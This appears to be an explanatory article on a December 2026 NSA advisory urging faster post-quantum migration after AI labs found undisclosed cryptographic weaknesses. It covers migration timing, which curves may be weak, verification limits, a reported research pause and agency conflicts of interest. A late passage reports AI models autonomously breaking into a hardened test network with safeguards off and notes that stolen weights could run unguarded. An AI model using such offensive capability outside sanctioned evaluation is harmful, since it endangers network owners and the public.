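NIST followed with a statement late on 3 December. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, but the confidence it expressed seems to cover only Anthropic's published research. By then British officials had confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use and had said there was "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The NCSC also said that this discovery was separate from the lattice papers. The British confirmation is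 weaker evidence than it seems, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, a close partner of the NSA, and may have learned of the discovery from the Americans.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software patch can remove them. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

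### Why organisations could act without knowing the reason

The government could withhold its reasons because most organisations already planned to do what it was asking. The secret discoveries changed the deadline but not the replacement algorithms. Stern (2026), in slides on the NSA's plans, traces the agency's choice of post-quantum algorithms to 2022. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed up the change, and the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) told civilian agencies how to carry it out. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) identified the NIST standards that organisations should abandon and their replacements.

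The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is moving fast enough. It is too slow if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration will take, and *z* is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and replacing its encryption takes 5. The last record it sends under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. If an attack becomes available in year 12, a spy who saved a copy of that record can read it 3 years too soon. The table uses earlier attack dates.

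| Attack available in | How much too soon (10 + 5 − *z*) | When the migration should have finished (*z* − 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 3 years | 2 years from now |
| 9 years | 6 years | 1 year ago |
| 6 years | 9 years | 4 years ago |
| 3 years | 12 years | 7 years ago |

In the last three rows, the hospital can't fully solve the problem, because a spy may already have recorded messages that will still be sensitive when the attack arrives. But it can limit the damage by migrating sooner. If the attack is six years away, finishing the migration in one year instead of five protects four years' worth of new messages.

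The calculation is different for signatures, because a forged signature is dangerous only while a computer still accepts it. For an ordinary website, *x* is therefore close to zero. But some devices check their software with an algorithm built permanently into a chip. If the NSA buys such a device today and uses it for 15 years, an attack that breaks the algorithm in year 12 would let an intruder install forged software for the last three years. The NSA therefore wants buyers to give priority to equipment they may be unable to update later.

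The NSA presumably has a better estimate of *z* than the hospital, but it published only a hint that *z* is smaller than people thought. The hint is enough to justify hurrying, but the hospital can't tell from it whether to cancel other projects or risk an outage by hurrying more. Soghoian fears a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems down.

The warning was also easier to follow because doing so would cause limited harm even if the NSA were dishonest. Academic cryptographers had spent years trying to break the candidates in NIST's competition, and had broken some of them. A company that still distrusts ML-KEM can combine it with an elliptic curve in a "hybrid", so that an attacker has to break both. According to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), the NSA had always recommended against hybrids but now allowed them, apparently because a widely available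 one would let organisations move faster. If the curve has the secret weakness, however, the hybrid depends on ML-KEM alone.

The warning by itself bound hardly anyone, and private companies were free to ignore it. The NSA can give orders to the owners of National Security Systems, but on 2 December it chose to "advise" them. These owners already faced a deadline, since equipment they buy from 1 January 2027 must generally support the new algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also connects the warning with that date.

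### Guessing which algorithm is weak

Cryptographers immediately searched the NSA's technical advisory for clues. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In the advisory, the NSA tells organisations to look for several algorithms it doesn't approve, including P-256, Curve25519 and every other elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It doesn't single out RSA, and it accepts RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure where the new signatures aren't ready. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody had announced progress in building quantum computers, and without it a new quantum algorithm would hardly be a significant threat.

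A new attack could break a small curve but not a larger one. The best public method needs about 2^128 steps to break a 256-bit curve and 2^192 to break a 384-bit one. If a hypothetical new method halved both exponents, the 256-bit curve would take 2^64 steps, which a state or a large company could carry out. The 384-bit curve would take 2^96, or about four billion times as many.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the advisory to name them with or without a new attack. This is a strong objection, because a list that would be the same either way can't show whether a new attack exists. The NSA had already dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015.

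Rumours are consistent with Valsorda's view. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers may call a system "broken" if any attack takes fewer steps than its designers promised, even an impractical one. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, confirmed that the government or a laboratory had briefed his company, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised moving quickly.

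Knowing which algorithm was weak would have helped defenders a lot. Suppose a bank has 10,000 systems, half protected by 256-bit curves and half by RSA, and can replace 2,000 a year. If it knew that only the curves were weak, it could replace those systems first and finish in two and a half years. Without that knowledge, replacing the last of them might take almost five. An attacker who found the weakness would know which half to target.

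### What outsiders could check

A reader could check that the replacement standards existed, study how they work, read Anthropic's lattice proofs and test whether a product used the new algorithms.

Readers had to trust the government and the companies about nearly everything else: that the weaknesses were real, that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, and that they did not affect the new standards. The last claim matters most, because if it is wrong, everyone would be moving from one weak system to another. Valsorda was somewhat reassured by the lattice papers, which suggested that the laboratories had tested the new algorithms and found nothing worse. But the papers show only the worst attack that Anthropic published, and the company was keeping other discoveries secret at the time.

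Most of the people making these claims were also not independent of one another. The government relied at least partly on the companies' disclosures, and the companies consulted the government about what to say. Academic cryptographers who could have given a separate opinion mostly kept quiet. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to more information if they spoke.

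A company with a practical attack on an elliptic curve could prove that it had one without revealing the method. Other people would pick a random point on the curve, and the company would publish the secret number that gives that point when multiplied by *G*. Anyone could check the answer with one multiplication. This would reveal which curve was weak, though, and if attacking the full-sized curve takes too much computation, the company could demonstrate the attack only on a smaller one. The demonstration also wouldn't show whether ML-KEM is safe.

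### The reported pause in research

Some laboratories had reportedly stopped looking for such weaknesses before the public heard of them. VandeHei's article in Axios on 6 December described an official request that laboratories pause some encryption research. The next day, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had almost stopped in November. If so, the work in Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November was either done before the pause or not covered by it.

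The same sources said the NSA was also considering sweeping restrictions on such research. It might require security clearances for some of the work, demand a first look at any important code-breaking result, and limit what AI companies' customers can do. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA did not answer Reuters but disputed the reports in its statement of 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency said it was not slowing technology down, which doesn't quite deny that it asked for a pause, since an agency could ask companies to stop one kind of research and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. The heads of the laboratories seem willing to cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research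 and who sees the results.

There is a good argument for a pause. Organisations need years to replace their encryption, while a model may find another attack in weeks. A description of the attack might fit on a few pages, so it would be much easier to steal than a model's weights. A laboratory would have to keep each new attack secret until its customers had migrated, and no laboratory is known to have reached Security Level 5.

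But a pause works only if other researchers don't find the same things, and Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If Chinese laboratories carried on with this research, they could have made up most of that gap.

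The pause also makes it harder to tell when an attack will become practical. Organisations need the best possible estimate, but the laboratories that could provide one have reportedly stopped working on it. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Yet the two companies are speeding up safeguards on their public and internal models against attacks on cryptography, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). If these safeguards are broad enough, they could keep honest cryptographers from using the best models to test the replacement encryption.

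### Attack knowledge that starts in companies

In most earlier cases, an agency knew about an attack and had to decide how much to tell companies. Here the companies knew first, or at least found out for themselves, and told the agency. IBM's designers had also discovered the attack that shaped DES themselves, and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. But they were specialists designing a cipher, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses they reported while testing what general-purpose models could do, and may well find more each time they test a new model.

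Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA already had these attacks. The agency says it is the country's largest employer of mathematicians, and Snowden's documents revealed little about its successes in breaking codes. Its decision to drop P-256 in 2015 could mean that it knew of a weakness or that it generally prefers larger keys. If the agency knew and kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages, organisations lost years in which they could have migrated without rushing. Soghoian thinks that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which officials decide whether to disclose software flaws, probably doesn't cover weaknesses in mathematics.

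AI models are catching up with state hackers in breaking into networks too. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to find one. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

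GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, well within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker. An amateur could not simply repeat the experiment, because the institute tested the models with their safeguards off. A real company with alert staff would also be harder to break into, since nobody was defending the test network and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. But a state that stole the model's weights could run it without safeguards, which might give the state a large supply of new attacks.

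States probably no longer have a monopoly on the most important methods of attack. A leading AI company may now know as much as an intelligence agency, or more, about mathematical weaknesses and software flaws. Agencies keep a clearer advantage in knowledge that comes from spying. A company can't use a model to work out from public information which administrator a foreign service has bribed, which shipment of servers it has tampered with or which laboratory it plans to attack next. Eavesdropping on stray signals takes equipment, a nearby building and practice, as well as a good idea.

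This weakens the case for letting agencies lead on encryption and software, since AI companies could take their findings to an open body such as NIST and explain them to its cryptographers. The case remains stronger for staff vetting and hardware, where companies depend on information that only governments collect. An agency still has a role in encryption and software, because somebody has to coordinate companies that would otherwise disclose a weakness at different times. The NSA did this quickly in December, when it got competitors to support one message on the day it issued its warning.

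However, a right to a first look would worsen the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency would receive reports of weaknesses from every leading American laboratory, and could use those weaknesses against foreign targets while advising everyone else to replace their encryption quickly. A company could reduce this risk by sending the same report to NIST or CISA, which don't collect foreign intelligence, and by agreeing in advance on a publication date. The date would have to allow for slow migrations, since publication would expose any hospital that had not finished. But without an agreed date, the NSA would have a reason to delay publication for as long as the weakness was useful for spying.
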